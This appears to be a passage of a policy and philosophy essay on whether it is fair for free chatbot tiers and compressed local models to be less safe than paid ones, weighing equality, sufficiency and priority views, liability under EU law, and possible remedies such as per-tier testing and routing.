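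Frankfurt's idea of "enough" doesn't suit chatbot safety well. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) describes it as reasonable contentment, which varies from person to person, and finds serious problems in his arguments. But a user may be content with a chatbot's answer about a drug dose because they don't know it is wrong. A minimum safety standard would have to limit the risk of serious harm instead, and there is no agreed limit.

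Parfit describes a third standard, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. He compares this to altitude. People high up find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, helping a badly off person is urgent because of how that person's life is going, whether or not anyone else is doing better. One way to write this is

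$$V = \sum_i \sqrt{w_i}$$

where *w* is how well each person's life goes. Raising someone from 25 to 26 adds about 0.10 to the total, and raising someone from 100 to 101 adds about 0.05, so the same benefit counts twice as much for the worse-off person. The square root is only an example, because Parfit leaves the strength of the priority to judgement.

Since *w* measures a whole life, a well-paid programmer with an unsafe local model gets no special priority. Parfit considers, but sets aside, a version that puts the most urgent needs first. A wealthy subscriber who writes about suicide has a more urgent need than a poor student with a homework question. Urgency seems the better guide for crisis safeguards, and this is a reason to offer the same safeguards on every plan.

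### Four cases

The standards agree on some cases and disagree on others.

| Case | Equality | Sufficiency | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The free model fails 5% of the time, the paid one 2%, and the alternative is no free model | Keep it, but regret the gap | Keep it; a complaint remains if 5% is too high | Keep it |
| The company could close the gap at no cost | Close it | Close it only if 5% is too high | Close it |
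| The company could close it only by making the paid model worse | Better in one way, on the telic view | No reason to do it | No reason to do it |
| Both users have the same model, but only one lives near a doctor | Equal products, unequal risks | The risk may be too high for one of them | Improvements matter more for the user without a doctor, if worse off |

If users have no free alternative, withdrawing the free model would cut their unsafe answers to zero, but only because they would get no answers. Judged only by equal exposure to unsafe answers, that would count as progress. The three standards therefore make sense only if they cover how well people fare overall, and on that basis all three favour keeping a free model that does more good than harm.

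Whether it does depends on the question. Suppose a safe answer is worth 1 to the user and an unsafe one costs *h*. If a share *f* of answers is unsafe, the average answer is worth

$$v = (1 - f) - f \times h$$

Let *h* be the harm an unsafe answer does, divided by the good a safe one does. The free model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time, so asking it does more good than harm on average if *h* is below 19. For the paid model, at 2%, the limit is 49. If *h* is 30, the paid model is worth asking and the free one is worse than no answer. Homework questions are far below both limits, but some questions about drug doses may not be. Without a chatbot, though, people would ask a neighbour or guess, which could be worse still.

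Sufficiency gives an odd result when a safety gap would cost nothing to close. If 5% is already acceptable, someone who cares only about sufficiency has no reason to want free users to get 2%. Frankfurt partly answered this by distinguishing having less than others from being treated without respect, according to a review of his 2015 book *On Inequality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A company that leaves a costless fix undone may be showing that some users don't matter to it, and they can resent that even if they have enough. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* goes further and considers it a weakness of the classic view to deny that inequality matters.

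A subscriber who objects that they paid for the better model still loses nothing if the free model catches up, because they paid to get good answers, not to have other people get worse ones. Parfit leaves special claims like the subscriber's out of his examples.

Some real gaps come close to this case. For example, the Q-resafe repair took little more than an hour to undo most of the damage compression had done to one model's safety.

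**Levelling down.** If the company makes the paid model as bad as the free one, subscribers lose and free users gain nothing. Telic egalitarians must say that this is better in one way, even if it is worse overall. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. He points out that, on the telic view, blinding the sighted would be better in one way even if it did nothing for the blind. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than one where everyone is, but adds that equality isn't all that matters. He argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection.

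The levelling-down objection is appealing partly because of the idea that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. Parfit doubts this. Many people think it would be bad if a mass murderer escaped punishment, even if the punishment would help nobody. He concludes that the objection has great force but isn't decisive. Parfit (2012) adds that egalitarians can't avoid it by saying that levelling down is always worse overall, since a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse. Deontic egalitarians can avoid it by holding that equality is worth pursuing only when it helps the people who have less.

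Nobody is likely to propose making paid models worse, but a proposal to delay subscribers' upgrades is realistic. Subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol four weeks before free users got Luna. A rule that both groups must be upgraded at the same time would have helped free users if it had led OpenAI to upgrade them sooner. Otherwise, it would only have levelled down, keeping subscribers on an older model for those four weeks without helping free users.

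A company can also improve one model at the other's expense. Suppose both models fail 5% of the time, and the company then moves safety staff from the free model to the paid one. The paid model's failure rate falls to 1% and the free model's rises to 7%. With equal numbers of users, the average falls to 4%. Someone who cared only about the total number of failures might approve, but anyone who values equality or gives enough priority to the worse off would not. With eleven free users for every subscriber, which is roughly ChatGPT's ratio, the average rises to 6.5%, and the change is worse by all three standards.

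Suppose two users have the same model, and it gives each of them unsafe health answers 5% of the time. One user's doctor corrects three in five of these before they do harm, so 2% of the model's answers remain dangerous. The other user has no doctor, so all 5% remain dangerous. The difference in harm is as large as the one between the free and paid models, even though both users have the same model.

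The developer isn't responsible for where doctors work, so a deontic egalitarian may see no injustice in what it has done. Parfit gives the example of someone who is about to hand out equal shares when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. On some deontic views, there is no reason to redistribute the shares, because nobody acted unfairly. But the developer decides how good the model is, and each improvement prevents more harm for the user without a doctor.

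### When there is nobody else to ask

*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that risk depends on context, not only on the model. The best recent evidence on whether the same error does more harm in some places is *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026), based on interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, education and journalism. People in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious tasks, sometimes in place of a lawyer, teacher or journalist. Popken and Raman conclude that this brings larger benefits but also makes harm more likely and more severe.

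Their examples suggest much depends on whether anyone checks the answer. Singapore's small claims tribunals work without lawyers, and a chatbot tells people how to file their documents. If it is wrong, a person may lose a claim they should have won. Lawyers in Singapore and Qatar use language models to translate documents, but they can check the translation before relying on it. One teacher in Mexico had students look for mistakes in ChatGPT's answers to maths and physics questions, while other teachers there said they had received no guidance on using such tools.

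Singapore is a rich country, so poverty isn't the only reason an error can go unnoticed. But people who can't afford a lawyer or who live far from a clinic are less likely to have someone who would notice an error.

The interviews don't measure how much harm an error causes. Popken and Raman spoke to experts and practitioners, who may not hear about every client or pupil a wrong answer has hurt. The project began in early 2023, so some of the examples may involve much weaker models than today's. To measure how the harm differs between places, researchers would have to follow similar wrong answers in each place and record how often someone caught them in time. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) offers a framework for part of this work. It evaluates a model in the setting where people use it and measures the scope, scale and likelihood of harm. None of the companies Popken and Raman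 spoke to said they had evaluated harms in many countries at once.

A higher cost of error is not in itself a reason to keep a model away from people who have nobody else to ask. If a safe answer is worth *b* instead of 1, the average answer is worth

$$v = (1 - f) \times b - f \times h$$

and each percentage point off the unsafe rate adds (*b* + *h*)/100. Suppose the lack of a lawyer makes a safe answer twice as valuable and an unsafe one twice as harmful. The model is then worth twice as much on balance, if it was worth anything before, and so is every improvement in its safety. Even someone who gave no special priority to the poor would then have reason to improve safety for these users first. The interviews are consistent with this, since people in poorer regions generally described the effects of language models as positive.

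### The argument for unfairness

The argument that the gap is unfair has four premises of its own:

1. The gap tracks disadvantage, so the people who get less protection tend to be worse off already.
2. It affects basic interests, such as health, legal rights and survival.
3. Someone could close it at a reasonable cost.
4. The people who bear it neither know about it nor chose it.

Together these premises make a strong case that doesn't depend on inequality being bad in itself. Someone who prefers the priority view would object to the safety gap because worse-off people are missing a benefit they could easily have. But each premise faces a serious objection, and the evidence for the first is only partial. Lower-income ChatGPT users are more likely to use weaker models, but most users in rich countries are also on the free plan.

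### A weak free model or none

If the safety gap mostly affects disadvantaged people, they also benefit most from a free model. A subscriber who lost access to one chatbot could pay for another, while someone who can't pay might have none. It seems strange to say that a company wrongs people by giving them something useful that it had no duty to offer.

The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer (2014), in *Exploitation in Clinical Research*, gives the example of a driver stuck in snow late at night. A passer-by could pull the car out in two minutes but asks for $200. The driver agrees and both sides gain, yet the passer-by seems to be taking unfair advantage. The same price might be fair from a professional who drives around looking for stranded cars and earns only $20 an hour on average. Whether an offer is fair therefore depends partly on what it costs the person making it, and outsiders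 rarely know what a better free model would cost a company.

The better-than-nothing defence relies on what philosophers call the nonworseness claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes this as the claim that dealing with someone can't be worse than leaving them alone if you had a right to leave them alone, you both benefit and consent, and nobody else suffers.

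Free chatbots meet these conditions only in part. A company generally has no duty to offer one, and most users probably benefit. But their consent is weak if they don't know about the safety gap. When a model helps someone hurt a third party, the last condition fails. The defence is therefore stronger when a model gives its user bad advice than when it complies with a harmful request, and stronger still if users know about the gap.

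According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about exploitation, including Wertheimer, doubt the nonworseness claim. Even if the claim is true, it may show that leaving people with nothing is worse than we thought, not that a poor offer is fine. These philosophers disagree about why a poor offer would be wrong. The usual answer is that its terms are unfair, but Ferguson argues in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* that this answer can't be sustained.

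Wertheimer also compares two medical trials in poorer countries. In one, researchers tested whether a short course of the drug AZT would stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. A long course was known to work but seemed too expensive for those countries. In the other, a company planned to test a drug meant for rich countries by giving some South American infants with breathing trouble a placebo, although effective treatment existed. Neither trial would have denied anyone treatment they would otherwise have got, but the AZT trial was an attempt to find a treatment that could reach people who couldn't get the long course.

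A model small enough for a cheap phone is like the short course. It is harder to defend a company that gives free users a less safe model when it could easily give them a safer one.

Failure-First objects that the defence compares a weak free model with no access instead of with safe access. It would accept the defence only if users knew about the difference and the company couldn't make the free version equally safe without abolishing it. Those conditions are sensible, but the project also claims that nobody would choose unequal safety in John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose rules for society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor. That claim is too strong because, as Parfit notes, Rawls's choosers want to do as well as possible themselves and don't care how far ahead others are. They would accept a weak free model that did more good than harm if the only alternative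 were no free model.

Even if a weak free model wrongs its users, banning it could make them worse off. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) argues that one can reasonably think both that an offer is wrong and that outsiders shouldn't prevent it. Wertheimer compares bans on such offers to a minimum wage, which helps workers if employers raise their pay but hurts them if employers stop hiring.

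Suppose a rule requires the free model to match the paid model's 2%, and the company must either improve it or withdraw it. If an unsafe answer does 10 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the average answer is worth 0.45 of a safe one when 5% are unsafe and 0.78 when 2% are. The rule then helps free users on average if the company is more than 58% likely to improve the model. If an unsafe answer does 15 times as much harm, the values are 0.20 and 0.68, and the threshold falls to 29%, because users lose less when a more harmful model is withdrawn.

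### Better than last year's best

Free models improve quickly, so a defender of the difference could say that they no longer threaten anyone's basic interests. In OpenAI's own comparison, a panel of physicians preferred the free model's written answers to those of doctors. GPT-6 Luna, which free users got in October, resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than the model subscribers had in August. The defender could add that if the August protection was good enough for subscribers, free users have little reason to complain about it in October.

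For someone who cares only about sufficiency, this is a good argument, provided the older paid model was safe enough. Shen and colleagues' study suggests it may not have been, at least for people with symptoms of psychosis, because even the paid versions of ChatGPT didn't reliably give them appropriate answers.

The argument is weaker against the priority view. Parfit says that being badly off is bad because people are "worse off than they might have been". The relevant comparison for a free user is therefore with the model they could have today, and last year's model matters only as evidence of what is possible.

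Newer products also aren't always safer. Motoring Research's *Crash test highlights vehicle safety 'double standard'* describes a crash between a 2019 Nissan pickup from Africa and a used 2015 pickup, the equivalent European model. The older European pickup got four stars out of five, while the newer African one got none. ChatGPT's free model has also had setbacks, such as its lower score in October on OpenAI's test of emotional dependence in teenagers.

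### Stricter safeguards and refused questions

Whether someone could close the gap at a reasonable cost depends on the gap. Testing a compressed copy for refusals before publishing it is cheap, but giving more than a billion free users the computing power that subscribers get would be expensive. Closing the gap may also harm users, because a stricter model can refuse harmless questions. People who have nobody else to ask lose the most from these refusals.

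Suppose a new filter cuts unsafe answers from 5% of all questions to 2% by blocking the other 3%, but also blocks another 10% of all questions that would have got safe answers. If a refusal neither helps nor harms the user, the filter is worthwhile when an unsafe answer does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a safe one does good. If refused users guess instead, and each refusal does as much harm as a safe answer does good, that threshold rises to 7.7. For many questions about drug doses, the relative harm of an unsafe answer is probably above both thresholds, while for homework questions it is below them. The objection is therefore a good one against strict filters on every topic, but weaker against filters limited to dangerous topics.

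Wertheimer gives the example of requiring infants on planes to have their own seats with a restraint. Infants are safer that way, but the evidence suggested that the requirement would lead to more infant deaths, because some parents would drive instead of buying another ticket. A cautious chatbot could similarly push people towards worse advice or an unfiltered local model.

Some safety improvements don't require more refusals. A model that gives correct doses produces fewer unsafe answers without refusing anything, and a helpline number can appear below an answer instead of replacing it. OpenAI's August tests suggest that the paid model's clearest advantage was in difficult medical tasks, and closing that part of the gap would mean giving free users better answers.

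Another of Wertheimer's examples suggests that different standards can sometimes be fair. The rotavirus vaccine protects infants from severe diarrhoea but can cause complications, so vaccination may be worth the risk where the disease is common but not where it is rare. A chatbot's answer about a drug dose might likewise be worth the risk in a village without a clinic but not in a city with several. But the vaccine would be the same wherever it was given. The example therefore supports accepting more risk from the same model where people need it more, but it doesn't justify giving those people a riskier model.

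### Cheaper and less safe cars

People often buy a cheaper product knowing that it is less safe. If that is acceptable for cars, it may be acceptable for chatbots, but not everyone accepts it even for cars. Global NCAP, for example, runs crash tests and campaigns for safer cars worldwide.

According to Global NCAP's *Hyundai falls short with zero star result in Africa*, the Grand i10 that Hyundai sells in Africa has no standard side protection for the head or body, and no standard stability control. Global NCAP's chief executive, Richard Woods, called this "continued double standard on safety" unacceptable. A Hyundai sold in Mexico would also get zero stars, according to RoadSafe's *Global NCAP's Car to Car Test Demonstrates Zero Star Double Standard*.

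Customers' incomes don't fully explain these differences. DriveSpark's *India-Made Kia Sonet SUV Gets 1-Star Safety Rating* reports that the South African version of this Indian-made car has two airbags and got one star for adult protection. The version for India has six airbags as standard, although India is poorer per head, so Kia was clearly able to build the safer version. Manufacturers also improve their cars. Global NCAP reports that the Toyota Starlet went from zero stars to four, and that the Maruti Suzuki Celerio rose to three once six airbags became standard.

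An airbag adds to the cost of every car, but once a developer has trained a model to behave safely, each further copy of that behaviour is almost free. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for giving cheap products less safety training. It is a stronger excuse for leaving out larger models and additional filters, which need computing power for every answer.

The comparison also depends on what buyers know. Someone choosing a car can look up its star rating. OpenAI publishes safety scores for its free and paid models in system cards, but few users are likely to read them, and many assume that every version of ChatGPT is the same. Users of a compressed copy that nobody has tested have no scores to look up. Not knowing how safe the copy is may not excuse its publisher. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person exploits someone if they gain unfairly and believe, or ought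 to believe, that this gain wrongs the other person. Someone who profits from an untested copy arguably ought to have tested it.

Telling users about the gap would make it less unfair, because they could check a dose with a pharmacist or avoid asking about some subjects. But it would help less where there is no pharmacist, and it wouldn't give much choice to someone who can't afford $20 a month. Global NCAP objects to zero-star cars even though anyone can read the ratings, and it is right to do so when the manufacturer already sells a safer version elsewhere.

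## Who should close the gap, and how

The fifth premise is that a specific party has a duty to close the safety gap. For a free chatbot, that party is easy to identify because one company trains the model, runs it and adds the filters. Several parties have usually handled a compressed model before it runs on a phone, and the company that puts it into an app can best check the finished product. European law doesn't require free models to be as safe as paid ones, although from 9 December 2026 it will make companies liable for more of the harm their software does.

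### From the developer to the phone

Suppose Meta publishes a small Llama model, a volunteer compresses it to 4 bits and uploads the copy, and a small company builds it into a free offline app. Someone with an old phone installs the app and asks about paracetamol. In Kadadekar's tests, two 4-bit copies of Llama 3.2 3B each had a refusal rate for harmful requests over 20 percentage points lower than the original's, so suppose this copy has the same fault.

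Meta knows how its original model behaves, but it won't know about the fault unless it tests the volunteer's copy. No developer can test every copy that other people make, but Meta could prevent much of the damage by publishing a tested 4-bit version of its own, as OpenAI did when it compressed gpt-oss before release. This takes little extra work, because developers already have the test prompts, the original model and the graphics cards. They can also reuse safety training across model sizes. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained both models with methods similar to those for Astra, its flagship, and that this brought advances in alignment to the cheaper models.

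The volunteer knows how the copy was made, but has probably checked only whether it still writes well. A basic safety test of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts would take 100 minutes, assuming answers of 300 tokens and a speed of 50 tokens per second. If the original refuses 90% of the harmful prompts, chance could shift the measured difference between the two models by about 3.7 points either way. The test would therefore catch a fall in refusals of 12 points or more, like those in Kadadekar's nine dangerous cases, but could easily miss the average rise of 2.6 points in harmful answers that Abbas and colleagues found.

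The volunteer earns nothing from the copy, though, and might stop uploading if the work became a burden. The website that hosts the file could at least ask uploaders whether they have tested for refusals, and mark the file as untested if they have not.

The app maker chooses the file, sets the chat format and decides whether to add a filter or a helpline number. One round of testing protects everyone who installs the app, and only the app maker can test the whole product before people use it. It can also replace the file with a better one later. Unlike the volunteer, it often benefits from the app, for example through advertising income or a grant. These are good reasons to give it the main responsibility for the finished product, even if Meta could have prevented this fault more easily.

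Users can do the least, because a copy with this fault still writes fluently and shows no sign of it in ordinary conversation.

### A free chatbot run by one company

OpenAI does all of this work itself for ChatGPT. Its own tests showed that the August models did worse on simulated self-harm conversations than the June one, so it knew about the decline when it released them. It could have put the older model back for everyone without asking users to download anything. A company in this position can't plausibly claim ignorance or blame someone else's copy, so it can only argue that a fix costs too much, that it would do harm elsewhere, or that the gap is too small to matter.

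ChatGPT's voice models show a more consistent gap than its text models. In July, subscribers got GPT-Live-1 by default and free users got GPT-Live-1 mini. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports how often the new models' responses stayed within the company's policies. OpenAI drew the test cases from recordings that users had agreed to share, choosing ones that its earlier voice models had handled badly.

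| Difficult spoken prompts about | GPT-Live-1 mini (free) | GPT-Live-1 (paid) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Personal data | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Self-harm | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The paid model led in all six categories, while the text models released a month later led in four categories each. OpenAI doesn't report whether the voice differences are larger than chance would produce. On a second set of prompts, with computer-generated speech, the paid model led in six categories, by at most three points, and tied in two.

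The gap was wider among the previous voice models, where the free one was 12 points behind the paid one on mental health and 14 behind on illicit behaviour. OpenAI narrowed the gap a great deal in one release while improving the paid model or keeping it level in most categories. Voice matters particularly for people who can't read or type easily, many of whom are poor. OpenAI has since released GPT-Live-1.1, so these scores may no longer describe what free or paid users get.

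### Which repair reduces the gap most

In the invented example from the opening section, poorer users sent 20% of their questions to a local model that gave unsafe answers 10% of the time, and richer users sent it 5% of theirs. Repairing the local model so that it fails only 3% of the time would cut the gap between the two groups' rates of unsafe answers from 1.6 percentage points to 0.55. Improving the light hosted model's failure rate from 3% to 2% would cut the gap only to 1.2.

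In practice, poorer users may rarely run local models, because most cheap phones can't. The table shows what happens if only 2% of their questions go to a local model and the other 18% go to the light one, while richer users' split stays the same.

| | Poorer users' unsafe answers (20% local) | Gap in points | Poorer users' unsafe answers (2% local) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.35% | 1.60 | 3.09% | 0.34 |
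| Local model repaired | 2.95% | 0.55 | 2.95% | 0.55 |
| Light model improved | 3.60% | 1.20 | 2.16% | −0.24 |

When there are few local users, improving the light model reverses the gap, while repairing the local model widens it. The repair still makes both groups safer, but richer users benefit more because they run more local models in this case. The wider gap is no reason to oppose the repair, so anyone ranking remedies should look first at how many unsafe answers poorer users get, and then at the gap.

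Repairing the local model prevents more unsafe answers than improving the light model only if local models handle more than about 12% of poorer users' questions. If *L* is that share and 5% of questions still go to the flagship, repairing the local model removes 7 × *L* points of unsafe answers and improving the light model removes 0.95 − *L*. The two are equal when *L* is 0.95 / 8, or 11.9%. Nobody knows the real share, but the memory limits of cheap phones suggest that it is below 12% in most places. Free hosted models therefore probably deserve attention first, except where an organisation, such as a health programme, installs local models for many people at once.

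### Five remedies

**Testing every released version** helps most with local models, where a bad copy can spread unnoticed. It only protects users if someone repairs or withdraws the copies that fail. Testing five compression levels in 20 languages means 100 combinations, which would take one graphics card about a week at 100 minutes each. A large developer could easily afford that, but hiring people to check the prompts and answers in 20 languages would cost far more.

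OpenAI tests its free and paid text models separately but doesn't publish all the results. On prompt injection, for example, it gave a score for the August version of Sol but said only that Luna did about as well as earlier models.

**Publishing scores by tier and language** would let outsiders see a gap and press a company to close it, as the voice scores do. OpenAI already publishes results by model and says in its documents which model each plan gets. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists a separate card for the free model, an addendum for a 29 October update to GPT-6 Luna, so the joint card from earlier that month may no longer describe what free users get.

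Scores by language are harder to find. OpenAI's August card doesn't break its safety scores down by language, and neither does the voice card, although people tested the voice models in several languages. Song and colleagues recommend that developers set measurable thresholds for each language they support. They also recommend building up to full safety tests in stages, starting with whether a model can read the script, and testing in the language itself instead of relying on translation. A mistranslated prompt can spoil a test, as the Bengali question about warming up a car did.

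Outside testers can check some of what companies publish. Gray Swan found that a single attack seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. These figures are little help in judging how often a model gets doses wrong. Publishing only such scores would also give developers a reason to make their models refuse too much.

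**Telling users which model they are on** costs almost nothing. The notice should say that the model is the smaller one and that users should check important answers, because a bare name such as "Luna" would help few people. Even so, the advice to check helps only users who have somebody to ask, and people stop reading notices that appear under every answer. Notices are worth adding alongside other remedies, but a company shouldn't use them as a reason to leave a known fault in place.

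**Giving every tier the same system-level safeguards** matters most in a crisis, when a helpline number may help more than a slightly better model. OpenAI describes one set of safeguards for both of its voice models, with the same monitoring for free and paid users. The system checks what the user and the model say during the conversation. It can interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support as text or end the call.

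The remaining gap mostly affects people outside the tiers, who have no account or use cheap third-party apps. A local app could at least include a small filter and a list of helplines.

**Routing serious questions to the flagship model** would give free users better answers where they need them most. Suppose one question in ten is serious. The light model gives unsafe answers to 21% of those and 1% of the rest, or 3% overall. The flagship gives unsafe answers to 11% of serious questions and 1% of the rest, or 2% overall. If a classifier recognises 70% of the serious questions and sends them to the flagship, free users' overall rate of unsafe answers falls to 2.3%.

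The classifier will also send some harmless questions to the flagship. If it sends 5% of them, the flagship gets 11.5% of all questions. If each flagship answer costs ten times as much as one from the light model, the company's total bill would roughly double, whereas giving everyone the flagship would raise it tenfold. Whether doubling the bill is reasonable depends on costs that companies don't publish.

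OpenAI already does something similar with voice, where both GPT-Live models can pass complex work to other OpenAI models. In text chats, the free plan's Think button doesn't send the question to Sol.

Routing makes more sense for complicated medical questions than for crises, because in August Sol clearly outperformed Luna on clinicians' tasks but not in conversations about self-harm. Routing may help least in languages with little training data, where a classifier is more likely to miss serious questions.

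For hosted chatbots, equal safeguards and some medical routing look like the best use of money. For local models, testing the copy people receive should come first, because choosing a sensible repair requires knowing what is wrong.

### The EU AI Act and compressed models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market, even for free. If a company uploads its model to a public website, the company is the provider, not the website. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a copy that the provider compresses itself counts as the same model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the computing power that went into the original also counts for distilled and quantized versions, so being small doesn't exempt a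 copy from the rules.

Somebody else who compresses the model almost certainly doesn't become a provider. Under the guidelines, people become providers only if their changes significantly affect a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

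Ordinary quantization comes nowhere near a third. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of text, and running text through a finished model takes about two. Suppose developers trained a model with *N* parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and AWQ runs 128 passages of 2,048 tokens through it, or 262,144 tokens in all. The share is then about

$$\frac{2 \times N \times 262{,}144}{6 \times N \times 10^{13}} \approx 9 \times 10^{-9}$$

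That is about nine billionths. AWQ and GPTQ require some further computation, but far too little to reach the one-third threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle consider the effect of a change instead. But a small model may refuse less often while its generality and capabilities stay the same. Even a modifier who did become a provider would have to document only the change.

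Developers of open-weight models don't have to keep the technical documentation, including test results, that other providers must keep, provided they meet two conditions. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer must publish the weights and basic information about the design. Developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones, whose providers must assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life. Phone-sized models are usually far below that level.

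So the Act is lightest for the models that people run on phones, and it doesn't require volunteers to test compressed copies. An app maker becomes the provider of an AI system, with separate duties that depend on the system's purpose. The EU deferred parts of the Act in mid-2026, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026). No duty on model providers requires a company to make its free model as safe as its paid one.

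### What injured users can claim

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on compensation for defective products. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or on a company's servers. A free chatbot is covered if a company supplies it as part of its business. Damage includes death, injury and medically recognised harm to mental health, but unequal treatment alone gives no right to compensation. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a court must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the claimant shows that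 this is likely.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and the existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect. A free user therefore can't win a case just by showing that Sol would have given a safer answer. The test is closer to whether a product is safe enough than to whether it is as safe as others, although courts must consider the needs of its intended users. A warning can't make a defective product safe, so a notice under each answer wouldn't protect a company from liability.

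The courts haven't yet decided whether a company is liable under the directive when its chatbot gives someone the wrong dose for their tablets. The directive says that information isn't a product, and gives e-books as an example, so the company could argue that the wrong dose is information, like a misprint in a book. The injured person could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer. The second argument seems better, because the directive explicitly includes AI systems.

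Responsibility falls on those in the supply chain who act commercially. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, so a volunteer who uploads a copy as a hobby will generally not be liable. If a company builds that copy into a commercial app, the company can be liable for defects in it. A company that compresses a model and sells the result may count as its manufacturer if the change is substantial, which usually means that the original manufacturer hadn't foreseen the change and that it raises the risk. Every developer of open models can foresee that people will quantize them, so whether quantization counts as a substantial change is open to dispute.

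Liability for missing updates has similar limits. The directive doesn't require manufacturers to provide updates. But if a product is defective because it lacks an update needed to keep it safe, a manufacturer still able to supply updates can't avoid liability by arguing that the product was safe when first sold. A company isn't responsible when an owner fails to install an update it supplied, and a court may reduce compensation if the owner was negligent. It is unclear whether an owner who lacked the phone storage or the money to download an update would count as negligent.

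The directive also does little for most of these users. It covers products on the EU market, so a user in Dhaka whose model was never supplied in Europe has no claim under it. Products on the market before 9 December stay under the 1985 rules.

### Rules outside Europe

Several policies outside Europe concern fairness in AI more generally. India's voluntary AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 include fairness and equity among their principles. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would give people a right to non-discrimination and to the correction of discriminatory bias, but the lower house still had to approve it. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 and Kenya's national strategy of 2025 both promote inclusion and AI suited to local needs.

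A regulator could build on these principles to demand safety scores in Hindi or Swahili, for example. But a principle of fairness doesn't settle whether a company may give free users a smaller model, or how much less safe that model may be. Song and colleagues recommend thresholds for each language, which are more specific but have no legal force.

### The case against mandates

A law requiring free and paid models to be equally safe could lead a company to limit or withdraw free use. Similarly, if a company had to meet a safety threshold in every language it officially supports, the cheapest response might be to remove Khmer from the list. People would probably keep writing in Khmer, but no one would have to test the answers.

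Rules that made developers responsible for every copy of an open model could do more damage, because a developer can't control what strangers do with its weights and might keep its next model on its own servers. That would hurt users in places where servers are expensive or far away. According to GSMA's *Looking beyond the cloud*, Africa has 18% of the world's population but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, and start-ups in poorer countries often pay for foreign cloud services in dollars while their own currencies fluctuate. Running a small model locally avoids much of this cost.

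This objection is strong against duties on volunteers and on developers of open models. Its overall strength is harder to judge because GSMA acknowledges there is still little evidence on how well local AI works in such places or what it costs. The objection is much weaker against duties on a company with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI already tests its free model separately and publishes many of the results, so a law requiring this would be unlikely to drive it out of the market.

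A more defensible rule would apply to companies that supply a model to many people, whether on a server or inside an app. They would have to test the exact version they supply, publish results for each tier and for the languages their users speak most, and offer the same crisis safeguards to everyone. A threshold based on the number of users would exempt small developers working in a single language. Public money could pay for shared tests in languages that no company finds profitable.

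Some people would still download untested copies from volunteers, and a law could hardly stop them. A free, tested 4-bit version from the original developer would probably help them more than a ban on untested copies.
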